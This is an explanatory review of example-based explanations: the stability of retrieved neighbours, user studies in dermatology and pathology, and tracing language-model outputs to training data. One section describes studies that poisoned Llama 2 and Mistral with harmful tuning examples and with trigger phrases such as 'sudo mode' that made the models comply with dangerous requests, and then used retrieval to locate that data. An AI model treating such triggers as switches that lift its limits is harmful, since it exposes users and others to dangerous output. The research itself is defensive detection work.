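Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts can have the same accuracy but retrieve different examples. Kolling and colleagues measured how much such networks differ by comparing pairs of ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they listed its similarity to every other test image at the last hidden layer of each network. They took the cosine between the two lists, so a score of 1 means that the image has the same position relative to the other images in both networks.

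Most images scored highly, but an average of 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the class of these low-scoring images, most of which were misclassified. A standard measure that averages over the whole dataset would not have shown this, since such pairs of networks typically score above 0.9 on it.

These results don't show how often the single nearest neighbour changes. The score is based on an image's similarity to all the others, so the nearest few can change places without affecting it much. However, Kolling and colleagues found that images with higher scores shared more of their nearest neighbours across the two networks. Within-class collapse probably makes the single nearest neighbour less stable, because tiny differences then determine which example is closest.

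Which classes lie next to each other can also change between training runs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their random seeds and represented each image with only two numbers. Cats lay next to dogs in all ten, but aeroplanes lay next to birds in only five. Two numbers leave little room to arrange ten classes, so ordinary networks may vary less, but the result suggests that the wrong-class neighbours of a borderline query may partly depend on the random seed.

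If the nearest neighbour changes when the network is retrained, that is not necessarily an error. *Responsibility* (2022) argues that different training runs produce different models and that explanations should capture the differences. If the hospital uses one particular network, the neighbours retrieved with it describe that network correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the retrieved scan as a fact about the disease or the training data, because another network with the same accuracy might have returned a different patient's scan.

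Ranking training examples by influence can also mislead. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared influence scores for 200 test examples and found that every method tested was extremely sensitive to the model's random initialization.

To check a retrieval system, a developer can train a second network from another random start and measure the neighbourhood overlap, the average share of neighbours that two representations have in common. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) defines this measure for comparing layers, but it works equally well for comparing networks. For N queries with k neighbours each, it is

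χ = (1/N) Σ (number of shared neighbours / k),

where the sum runs over the queries. If three queries share 7, 2 and 9 of their ten neighbours, the overlap is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6.

The right baseline is the overlap expected by chance within a class. If each network picked ten examples at random from the same class of 5,000, they would share 0.2% of them on average. An overlap of 30% would therefore show that the choice is far from arbitrary, even though most of the neighbours differ between the networks. If the overlap were near 0.2%, the neighbours would provide little information beyond the class.

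The overlap for a single query can also show which predictions to check. In the example, the query that shares only two neighbours deserves a closer look, since Kolling and colleagues found that networks often misclassify the images they represent differently. The display should still show the neighbours from the network that made the prediction. Showing only examples that both networks retrieve would look more stable, but it would hide the disagreement and no longer describe the network in use.

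## Showing the retrieved examples to people

A retrieved example can pass all of these checks and still not help the person who sees it. Researchers have looked for four kinds of benefit: preference (whether people like examples better than other explanations), trust (how far they say they would rely on the system), understanding (whether they can predict what the network will do, including when it will be wrong), and better decisions (whether they get more answers right with the examples than without them). Evidence of one benefit is only weak evidence of the others. For example, a doctor could like the retrieved scans and trust the classifier more because of them, but make worse diagnoses if the scans make its mistakes look convincing.

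### What people prefer

Jeyakumar and colleagues built *ExMatchina* for a study of preference. They recruited 455 people online and showed them an input, the class a network predicted, and two explanations picked at random from six methods. The participants chose the better explanation in each of 4,970 comparisons. One method showed the nearest training examples, and the other five marked the parts of the input that mattered to the prediction. The table gives the share of its comparisons that each method won. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of data.

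| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeat traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

People strongly preferred retrieved examples to other explanations, except on text, where they preferred LIME, which highlights words and labels them as positive or negative. The nearest training texts often seemed unrelated to the query, while the retrieved images usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position.

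These figures measure only preference. Participants did not have to use the explanations for a task, and the networks were right about most of the inputs, so the study could not show how the examples affect people when the network is wrong. Jeyakumar and colleagues say that the results show what appeals to people without expertise in machine learning, not which method is superior. They also noticed that people disliked counterintuitive explanations, such as a map that highlights the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. But if the network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, that map is the more useful explanation.

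### How a neighbour can defend a wrong answer

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) studied trust and how people judge a network's mistakes in two experiments with 349 people. Participants saw handwritten digits with the network's answers and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each answer was correct. Some also saw the three nearest neighbours that a twin system had retrieved, with their labels. The others saw three unrelated digits with labels, so both groups had about the same amount to look at.

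The neighbours made no reliable difference to the ratings of right answers, but they raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. These effects are fairly small, between 0.3 and 0.4 of a standard deviation, and most people could still tell that the answers were wrong.

In one example, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the twin system retrieved zeros that look like sixes. The network had placed the query's feature vector among the zeros, so the search through all the training digits returned the few zeros that most resembled the query. Those zeros are correctly labeled and do resemble the query, but some sixes in the training set may look even more like it, and the reader doesn't see them. A twin system makes this omission more likely because it weights features by their contribution to the predicted class.

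Ford and colleagues suggest that people judged the mistakes less harshly because the neighbours showed that the network was behaving consistently. If so, the higher ratings may partly reflect better understanding, since the reader can see why the network took this 6 for a 0. But the rating scale can't distinguish readers who understood a mistake from readers who believed it, and that difference matters a great deal for a doctor deciding on treatment.

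Showing people neighbours as explanations made no significant difference to their trust in the system, but the error rate did. The first experiment compared error rates of 3%, 30% and 60%, and the second compared 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%. People who saw the lowest rate reported the most confidence in the system, and trust fell once errors exceeded about 4%. This threshold is approximate because the second experiment used only 25 digits. An error rate of 4% meant one mistake and 12% meant three, so trust fell somewhere between the first mistake and the third.

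The participants could also read the digits themselves, so they noticed the mistakes. A doctor may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong, and until then won't see the errors that would lower their trust in the model. Plausible neighbours are probably more dangerous in diagnosis than they were in this study.

### Marking the matching parts

Cunningham and Nugent observed that readers may not see why a retrieved case is relevant, since they may lack the knowledge that the system used to find it. One remedy is to mark which part of the query resembles which part of the training example. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes a four-step method for doing this.

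1. Calculate how much each region of the query contributes to the predicted class, and put a box around the most important one.
2. Retrieve the 50 nearest neighbours of the whole query.
3. In each neighbour, keep only the regions that are at least about a fifth as important as that image's most important region.
4. Among all the regions that remain, find the one whose activations are closest to those of the boxed region in the query. Display that training image with a box around the region.

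The displayed image may therefore be any of the 50 neighbours, so a caption should not call it the nearest.

To test what the boxes add, Kenny and colleagues asked 163 people to rate 24 misclassified photographs from ImageNet. Each person saw 12 with boxes and 12 without, and the researchers swapped the two sets between groups. The boxes mattered only for photographs that could reasonably have more than one label. In one set, four such photographs averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. One showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had classified as "lemon". The boxes linked a lemon on the pie to the flesh of a lemon in a training photograph, and people who saw them were more willing to accept that label. This seems reasonable, since the photograph does contain lemons.

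The evidence for this effect is weak. Kenny and colleagues chose the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings, and reported the result for only one of the two sets. They also used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and got a p-value of 0.036. A two-tailed test would double this to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A box can also give a false impression of precision. In one experiment, hiding the most important region of ImageNet photographs barely lowered the score for the predicted class, probably because the rest of the photograph still held enough clues. The network may therefore have responded to the boxed region without its prediction depending on it. Boxes look more useful for exposing shared shortcuts. In another example, a network classified a zebra as a fence, and the marked parts were blue background and grass. A reader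 who saw only the two whole photographs could easily have missed these cues.

### Predicting what the network will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, with 149 people and a classifier that decides whether a photograph is about baseball. Participants first predicted its answers for 20 photographs shown alone. One group then saw 40 more photographs alone, while the other saw the same 40, each with its four nearest neighbours. After every prediction, participants learned the classifier's answer.

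In the last 20 photographs, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of the classifier's answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for the others. The difference is statistically clear, but the neighbours only raised people to about the score they could have reached with a simple rule. The classifier was correct on 14 of every 20 photographs, so a person who recognised baseball and assumed that the classifier always would too could have scored 14.

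People seem to have predicted the classifier's choice largely by counting how many neighbours belonged to each class. The neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and hurt when most did not. The researchers had picked photographs whose neighbours often came from the wrong class. They also found the neighbours on a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances. Neighbours found using the full feature vectors might be a better guide.

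Seeing the neighbours also made people's own labels for the photographs less accurate. The group that saw neighbours labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly before seeing any. With four neighbours, the figure fell to 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the group that saw none stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, only 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the correct label, compared with 99% of those who didn't. Some people may have mixed up the two questions and given the classifier's answer as their own.

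### Diagnoses with and without similar cases

The largest improvements come from medicine, where several studies had doctors diagnose the same images with and without similar cases from a database. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023), one experienced dermatologist and eight trainees each sorted 100 skin images into seven categories. A day later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time rotated by 180 degrees and shown next to the six nearest images and their labels. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

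The doctors corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed only 20 correct ones to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new diagnosis matched the majority label of the six neighbours, which suggests that the neighbours sometimes misled them. The doctors mistook 81 harmless marks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, down from 171, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct diagnoses but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones.

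Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, ran a similar test with four pathologists and 50 microscope slides. The pathologists read the slides twice, a month apart, and saw five similar slides at the second reading. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% in grading liver cancer into four classes, and from 85% to 91% in finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes.

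One pathologist did worse on the lymph nodes, falling from 92% to 88%, while becoming more confident. With 25 slides per task, that is a difference of one slide and may be chance. But confidence rose for every pathologist on both tasks, so it did not distinguish the pathologists who had improved from the one who hadn't. The four also agreed more often. On liver cancer, they all gave the same grade for 48% of slides, up from 20%. Agreement is weak evidence of quality here, because people who look at the same five reference slides would tend to agree even if those slides were misleading.

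Two studies of diagnosing lung disease from CT scans found very different improvements in accuracy. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed 18%, 28% and 44% of 50 scans correctly without help, and 84%, 82% and 90% with it. The help included a textbook and filters for clinical information as well as similar scans, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scans alone. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, published in 2025, reports accuracy of 53.6% with similar scans and 35.7% without, for three readers. It describes this difference only as a trend. The readers spent 50 seconds less on each scan but 50 seconds more looking things up, so the system saved no time overall.

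| Study | Readers | Task | Accuracy without similar cases | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gassner and colleagues | 9 | Skin, seven categories | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Liver cancer grade | 51% | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Cancer in lymph nodes | 85% | 91% |
| *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* | 3 novices | Lung disease | 30% | 85% |
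| *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* | 3 | Lung disease | 35.7% | 53.6% |

The skin and slide studies had no control group that read the images twice without help, so practice may explain part of the gain. Practice is unlikely to explain most of a 20- or 30-point rise, since a second look at the same image gives a doctor little new information.

A more serious problem is that most of the benefit may have come from the neighbours' labels. In the skin study, a simple vote among the six neighbours was right 89.2% of the time. Even with the neighbours in view, two of the nine doctors did better than the vote on their own images and seven did worse. A person who knew nothing about skin and copied the most common label would have beaten the average doctor, whether or not the doctor saw the neighbours. The study therefore shows that the labels contain useful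 information, but not that doctors gained anything by comparing the images. To test that, researchers would have to give another group the labels without the images.

The closest thing to such a test also comes from dermatology. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared three forms of network output as support for people making diagnoses, and found that class probabilities helped more than similar images. According to Gassner and colleagues, users also tended to prefer the probabilities in the long term. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) had earlier expected similar images to help clinicians more. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, they had found that retrieval was about as accurate as the probabilities and coped much better with diseases missing from the network's training classes.

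The doctors in the skin and slide studies saw similar cases as a second opinion, without a network's prediction to accept or reject. Those results therefore can't show whether a neighbour helps a doctor catch a classifier's mistake, which is the main reason for displaying it as an explanation.

### Adding examples of other classes

Showing people nearest neighbours that all come from the predicted class can increase overreliance, the tendency to accept a system's answers when they are wrong. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people accepted as many as 81.5% of a network's wrong answers about bird species. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the examples, because many species look so alike that the nearest photographs of the wrong species seem to confirm the mistake.

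Sixty people who were not bird experts took part in a test of a different display. Each person saw 30 photographs, each with a predicted species, and decided whether the prediction was right. The photographs came from a pool of 600, half of which the network had got wrong. For 33 people, the display included the five nearest training photographs of the predicted species. The other 27 saw the nearest training photograph from each of the five species that the network considered most likely.

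A single accuracy figure hides what happened. If a network is wrong in a share e of cases, and people accept a share a of its right answers and reject a share r of its wrong ones, the share of correct judgements is

(1 − e) × a + e × r.

The last row of the table applies this formula to the error rate of 11.4% that the network had on the full test set.

| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example from each of five species |
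|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct judgements in the study | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Correct judgements at the network's usual error rate | 83% | 76% |

The mixed examples more than doubled the share of mistakes that people caught, but they also made people doubt more of the right answers. In the study, where about half the answers were wrong, the overall share of correct judgements rose. At the network's usual error rate, it would fall, and people who accepted every prediction without looking would do better than either group, with 89% correct. The mixed examples improve the overall share only if the network is wrong more than about 29% of the time.

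This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if they saw fewer mistakes, which they might not. It also treats all errors as equally bad. Out of 1,000 ordinary predictions, the mixed examples would help people catch about 31 more mistakes but lead them to doubt roughly 99 more right answers. If a doubted answer means a second look at the scan and a missed mistake means an untreated haemorrhage, a hospital would accept about three unnecessary checks for each extra mistake caught. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the loss of confidence could do harm where people have to act fast.

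The study shows that the choice of examples strongly affects how people use them. Both groups saw examples, so it can't show whether seeing five neighbours of the predicted species is worse than seeing none.

### Designing the display

The bird study is the best reason to show the nearest example of another class next to the plain nearest neighbour. For the haemorrhage classifier, the display could read "Nearest training scan: haemorrhage, distance 0.31. Nearest scan without haemorrhage: distance 0.34." The doctor can then judge which scan the new one resembles more, instead of only whether it resembles the first. With many classes, the most useful contrast is probably the nearest example from the class with the second-highest logit. To limit needless doubt, the system could add the contrasting example only when the top two logits are close, although none of these studies tried that. The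 doctor would then see no contrasting example when the network makes a mistake with high confidence.

The doctor should record a diagnosis before seeing the retrieved neighbours. In Glasgow and colleagues' study, participants labelled photographs with the neighbours in view, and their own labels got worse. If the first diagnosis is recorded, the doctor can compare it with the neighbours, and the hospital can count how often doctors change a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing them.

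Boxes around matching parts are better left off until the reader turns them on. They can show that two scans share only a hospital's stamp, but they may also make a doubtful answer easier to accept. For text, the display should highlight words alongside the retrieved texts, because few people chose retrieved texts over highlighted words.

Developers can also use examples to teach people about a system before they rely on it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, propose this for stroke rehabilitation to reduce reliance on wrong outputs. They note that earlier work mostly offered explanations only at the moment of decision. Such training could include the network's known mistakes and the convincing neighbours retrieved for them, so that doctors learn that a good match can accompany a wrong answer. It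 should also state the network's error rate on local cases, because people can't adjust their trust to mistakes they never see.

Published gains may not carry over to a hospital's own scans and staff, so the hospital can test a display before adopting it by randomly assigning doctors to four groups: no help, the prediction alone, the prediction with its nearest neighbour, and the prediction with both the neighbour and a contrasting example. Without the second group, nobody can tell whether the neighbour adds anything to the prediction. The test should report separately how often doctors accept right predictions and how often they reject wrong ones. It can include extra wrong predictions so that there are enough to count, as long as the hospital then recalculates the overall result for the usual error rate. Asking doctors which display they liked best is no substitute for this test. Ford and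 colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues whose title says that such subjective measures "can be misleading".

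## Retrieving training examples for a language model's output

A classifier gives one answer per input, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the last hidden layer produces a feature vector, the output layer uses it to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token using the resulting probabilities. A 300-token answer therefore has 300 feature vectors, and a developer has to decide which of them to compare before searching.

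A language model's training data come in two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text, often trillions of tokens of it. Developers then tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts with suitable answers. Facts in an answer are more likely to come from pretraining, while habits such as refusing certain requests are more likely to come from tuning. A search of only the tuning set returns a nearest example even when that set had no influence on the answer, so the display should state which data were searched.

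### Choosing which tokens to compare

Explaining one token at a time is the closest parallel to explaining a classifier. In most language models, the output layer computes a token's logit from the feature vector at the position just before it. If some position in a training text has almost the same feature vector, the model produces almost the same logits there. But searching for such a position requires a stored vector for every training token. Vectors for 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 25 petabytes at 4,096 numbers per vector, a common length for models with about eight billion weights.

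Most systems therefore store one vector per text. Many use the last token's vector, because a token's vector usually depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text. But the model uses this vector to predict what follows the answer, which is often just an end marker, so the vector may reflect the answer's form more than its content.

The alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. A position-weighted average gives later tokens more weight, for instance by multiplying the first vector by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then dividing their sum by the sum of the weights. Suppose a training text has four tokens with the feature vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every token of the query has the vector (1, 0).

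| Vector used for the training text | Value | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Plain average | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.95 |
| Position-weighted average | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.83 |

The same text is a close match by either average and no match at all by its last token.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token with the position-weighted average by using each to select 10,000 tuning examples from 200,000. Models tuned on examples selected with the weighted average scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9 on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, compared with 61.2, 59.2 and 65.9 for the last token. Models tuned on different random selections varied by up to 1.5 points on a single test, so this is only weak evidence for averaging.

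If a reader doubts one sentence of an answer, it makes sense to average over that sentence alone. With tuning data, averaging over the answer without the prompt keeps a shared question from dominating the match. Methods that compare gradients also require choosing which tokens to include. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes computing the error on only the answer's tokens, then comparing gradients by cosine similarity so that long answers do not dominate.

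### Hidden-state similarity and its simpler rivals

Researchers who compare ways of tracing outputs to training data call this kind of search representation similarity, or RepSim. For a language model it usually works as follows.

1. Choose the data to search, and cut long documents into passages.
2. Run each passage through the finished model, using the same format as in training. For tuning data, this means the prompt followed by its answer.
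3. Store the feature vector of the last real token. Software often fills short texts with padding tokens so that it can process several together, and a padding token's vector would be meaningless here.
4. Run the query, which is the user's prompt followed by the model's own answer, in the same way.
5. Rank the stored passages by cosine similarity to the query, and show the text of the closest ones.

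A much older rival, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Each shared word adds

weight × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A)),

where the weight is larger for rarer words, f is how often the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length. The constants k and b control how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score and how much long passages lose. BM25 is cheap enough for enormous collections, but it misses a passage that states the same thing in other words.

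The other common alternative is a separate embedding model, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It can match a paraphrase, and its vectors stay valid when developers retrain the language model. However, neither alternative uses the language model, so neither can show how that model arrived at its answer, just as a search among raw images can't for an image model.

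### Finding the tuning data behind an unwanted behaviour

Hidden-state similarity has worked best on small tuning sets that contain a known cause of the output. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with about seven billion weights each, on mixtures of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, in which the answer complied with a dangerous request. They then searched the tuning data for examples similar to the tuned models' harmful answers.

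In this test the harmful examples, at least as a group, caused Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. It complied with 0.24% of them before tuning, 0.48% after tuning on harmless examples alone, and 90.48% after tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples.

The experiments compared RepSim with three gradient-based estimates of influence. In the table, "first example" is the share of queries for which the top-ranked example was the right kind. "Coverage" is the share of all the right examples that appeared in a list just long enough to hold them all. The trigger test used phrases such as "sudo mode" that made a model comply with harmful requests. The right examples were those with the same phrase as the query.

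| Test and model | First example, RepSim | First example, best gradient method | Coverage, RepSim | Coverage, best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples in 250, Llama 2 | 97.7% | 7.3% | 51.3% | 14.3% |
| 20 harmful examples in 250, Mistral | 96.0% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Five trigger phrases, Llama 2 | 100% | 42.6% | 91.3% | 26.9% |
| Five trigger phrases, Mistral | 95.7% | 20.0% | 88.9% | 19.3% |

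The single nearest example was nearly always of the right kind, but the rest of the list was sometimes poor. For Mistral, the 20 closest examples included only about three of the 20 harmful ones, compared with between one and two for a random list. A developer who deleted those 20 closest examples would leave most of the examples that caused the unwanted answers in the training data. It is safer to search from many unwanted answers, combine the results, and look for what the retrieved examples have in common.

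The comparison also somewhat favors similarity. It counts an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the query, which is close to measuring whether the two are alike. The gradient methods used dot products, which perform badly on language models for much the same reason as on images.

Jiao and colleagues ran a harder test that included gradient methods based on cosine similarity. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked the whole set by similarity to other unsafe examples. They then repeated the test after adding look-alikes, which are conversations where a model answers a dangerous request safely, for instance by refusing. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank above the rest and below 0.01 for a random order. LESS is a gradient method that also accounts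 for how the training algorithm scales its steps.

| Method | Model | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | Pythia 1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| LESS | Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| RepSim | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| RepSim | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
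| WildGuard | not used | 0.827 | 0.817 |

RepSim did best on both Llama models, but on the larger one its near-perfect score fell by two fifths when the data included safe answers to dangerous requests. Developers often add such answers to real tuning sets on purpose. Deleting everything RepSim retrieved would therefore remove some of the examples that make the model safe, so someone has to read the results first. Adding the safe answers hardly lowered the score of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful text. WildGuard is the better tool when the developer already knows that the problem is harmful content, while similarity search is more useful for odd behaviour that no existing classifier covers.

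To confirm that the retrieved examples matter, the developer has to remove them and tune the model again. Jiao and colleagues did this with the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and the model became safer, but they did not report the same test for RepSim. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that removing small sets of examples chosen by influence changed a model's behaviour predictably. It adds that simple comparisons of vectors are often enough to find harmful examples when the tuning data closely match the situation in which the model misbehaves. Removing examples and tuning again is usually practical because tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute, unlike repeating pretraining.

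Saving computation and storage used to be a stronger reason to use similarity. RepSim needs only one pass through the model per example, while a gradient also needs a backward pass and produces a far longer list of numbers. Jiao and colleagues estimated that picking examples by RepSim and then tuning took six times as much computation as tuning alone, compared with eleven times when the examples were picked by gradients. Compression has since made gradients much easier to store. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024, and reports that this line of work has reached models with 70 billion weights.

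Gradient scores are not a reliable standard for judging similarity methods, though, and either could be wrong when the two disagree. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) report in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that methods for retrieving training examples disagree a great deal. They compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or word overlap. They tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights on each of five datasets, and scored 1,000 random training texts for every combination.

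One study measured how well one retrieval method's scores predict which of two training texts another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, only word overlap and embedding models reached 65%. Hidden-state similarity is therefore a poor way to shortlist texts for a gradient method, because it may leave out the texts that the gradient method would rank highest.

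Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest texts that different methods returned for the same query, choosing the queries on which two methods' results overlapped most and least. Even on the queries with the most overlap, RepSim and plain gradients shared only two of five texts for mathematics problems and for reading comprehension, three for programming and for fact tracing, and four for general instructions.

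The retrieved texts suggest why. On mathematics, RepSim often returned problems with a similar layout but no obvious connection in subject, while an embedding model returned problems on related subjects. BM25 often matched stock phrases that recurred in the prompts. RepSim, gradients and one of the embedding models sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have little in common except the kind of reply they train the model to give. Grouping texts this way helps someone find the source of a behaviour but makes it harder to find the source of a statement.

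The disagreement may partly result from Schoenegger and Roth's choice to score hidden states by dot product, since cosine similarity might agree better with the other methods. Their term "functional alignment" could also mislead, because it refers to the correlation between two methods' scores. They showed that the methods measure different things, but they did not remove any texts and retrain the model, so they did not show which method best predicts a text's effect on it.

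### Tracing a fact to its source

Finding where a model learned a fact is harder than finding the source of a behaviour, because many texts can share a subject while only a few state the fact. In older tests, these supporting texts also shared distinctive words with the question, so BM25 and RepSim often beat gradient methods. Jiao and colleagues reduced this overlap by replacing names in the supporting texts with related wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The table shows the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50.

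| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| RepSim | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| LESS | 50.0% | 57.3% | 49.1% |

On the largest model, RepSim did as well as the best gradient method on this measure, but it trailed on the smaller models. Every method missed more than a third of the supporting texts.

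Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested more directly whether a method can tell a source from a text that merely resembles it. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, then continued pretraining nine models on them. They asked each model questions about the articles, some plain and others disguised, for instance by role play or unrelated filler. For each article they also made a decoy that kept the subject, the name and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method succeeded if the ten texts it ranked highest included the original article or another version that kept the facts.

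The best of eleven text searches succeeded 37.3% of the time on average. Adding evidence from hidden states raised this to 42.3%. For each document D, this method averages the hidden vectors of its tokens to get v_D. It represents the answer by adding up the output weights w_y of its tokens, and scores the document by

cos(Σ w_y, v_D).

At the last hidden layer, the log-probability of a token y rises fastest in the direction of w_y minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output weights. The method drops this weighted average to save computation. A high score therefore suggests that pushing the model's hidden state towards the document's average would make the answer more likely. The system combines this score with the similarity from an embedding model.

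A scorer trained on answers with known sources did best, but it still succeeded only 52.2% of the time. Its training included the decoys, which taught it to distinguish examples that support an answer from examples that only resemble it. Most developers don't have answers with known sources to train such a scorer on.

In real pretraining data the problem is worse, because a well-known fact may appear in thousands of documents. Retrieving a page that states the fact shows that the training data contained it, but not that the model learned it from that page, since the model might have given the same answer without it. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, describe any tracing done after the event as probabilistic. They contrast it with putting identifiable markers into the data before training, which gives more explicit evidence but requires planning. A nearest-neighbour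 search is therefore not enough to prove that a model learned from a particular document.

### Searching a whole pretraining set

A more modest aim is to show the reader training text related to the answer. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, can do this with its pretraining data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents the results as evidence of similarity, not causation.

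The searchable data cover about 1.5 trillion tokens, split into 11 billion passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens each. Storing one vector of 1,024 numbers per passage would take about 45 terabytes at full precision. Guide Labs compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the index takes up 808 gigabytes. The index stays on disk, and each query loads only the relevant parts.

To explain an answer, the system splits it into passages, runs each passage through the language model and averages the hidden vectors of its tokens. It then searches for the closest stored passages and returns identifiers that readers can use to find and check the source documents.

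The paper defines retrieval as similarity under the model's own encoder, but the stored vectors come from a separate embedding model that Guide Labs had already run over the data to label it with concepts. A small additional network converts Steerling's averaged vector into the embedding model's format. The result therefore depends on three networks, and a passage could score as similar because of the conversion or the embedding model. This weakens the main advantage of hidden states over a separate embedding model, the guarantee that the similarity is the language model's own.

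Guide Labs tested the index by using 1,000 stored passages as queries, and 96.8% of them appeared among their own ten nearest results. This is good evidence that the compression and the fast search work, but weak evidence of how well the conversion places a newly written answer, which has no exact copy in the index. Developers could test this by having people judge whether the retrieved passages relate to a sample of answers, and comparing them with the passages that BM25 and the embedding model find from the answers' text alone. If the language model's vectors don't improve the results, searching by text alone is simpler and easier to explain.
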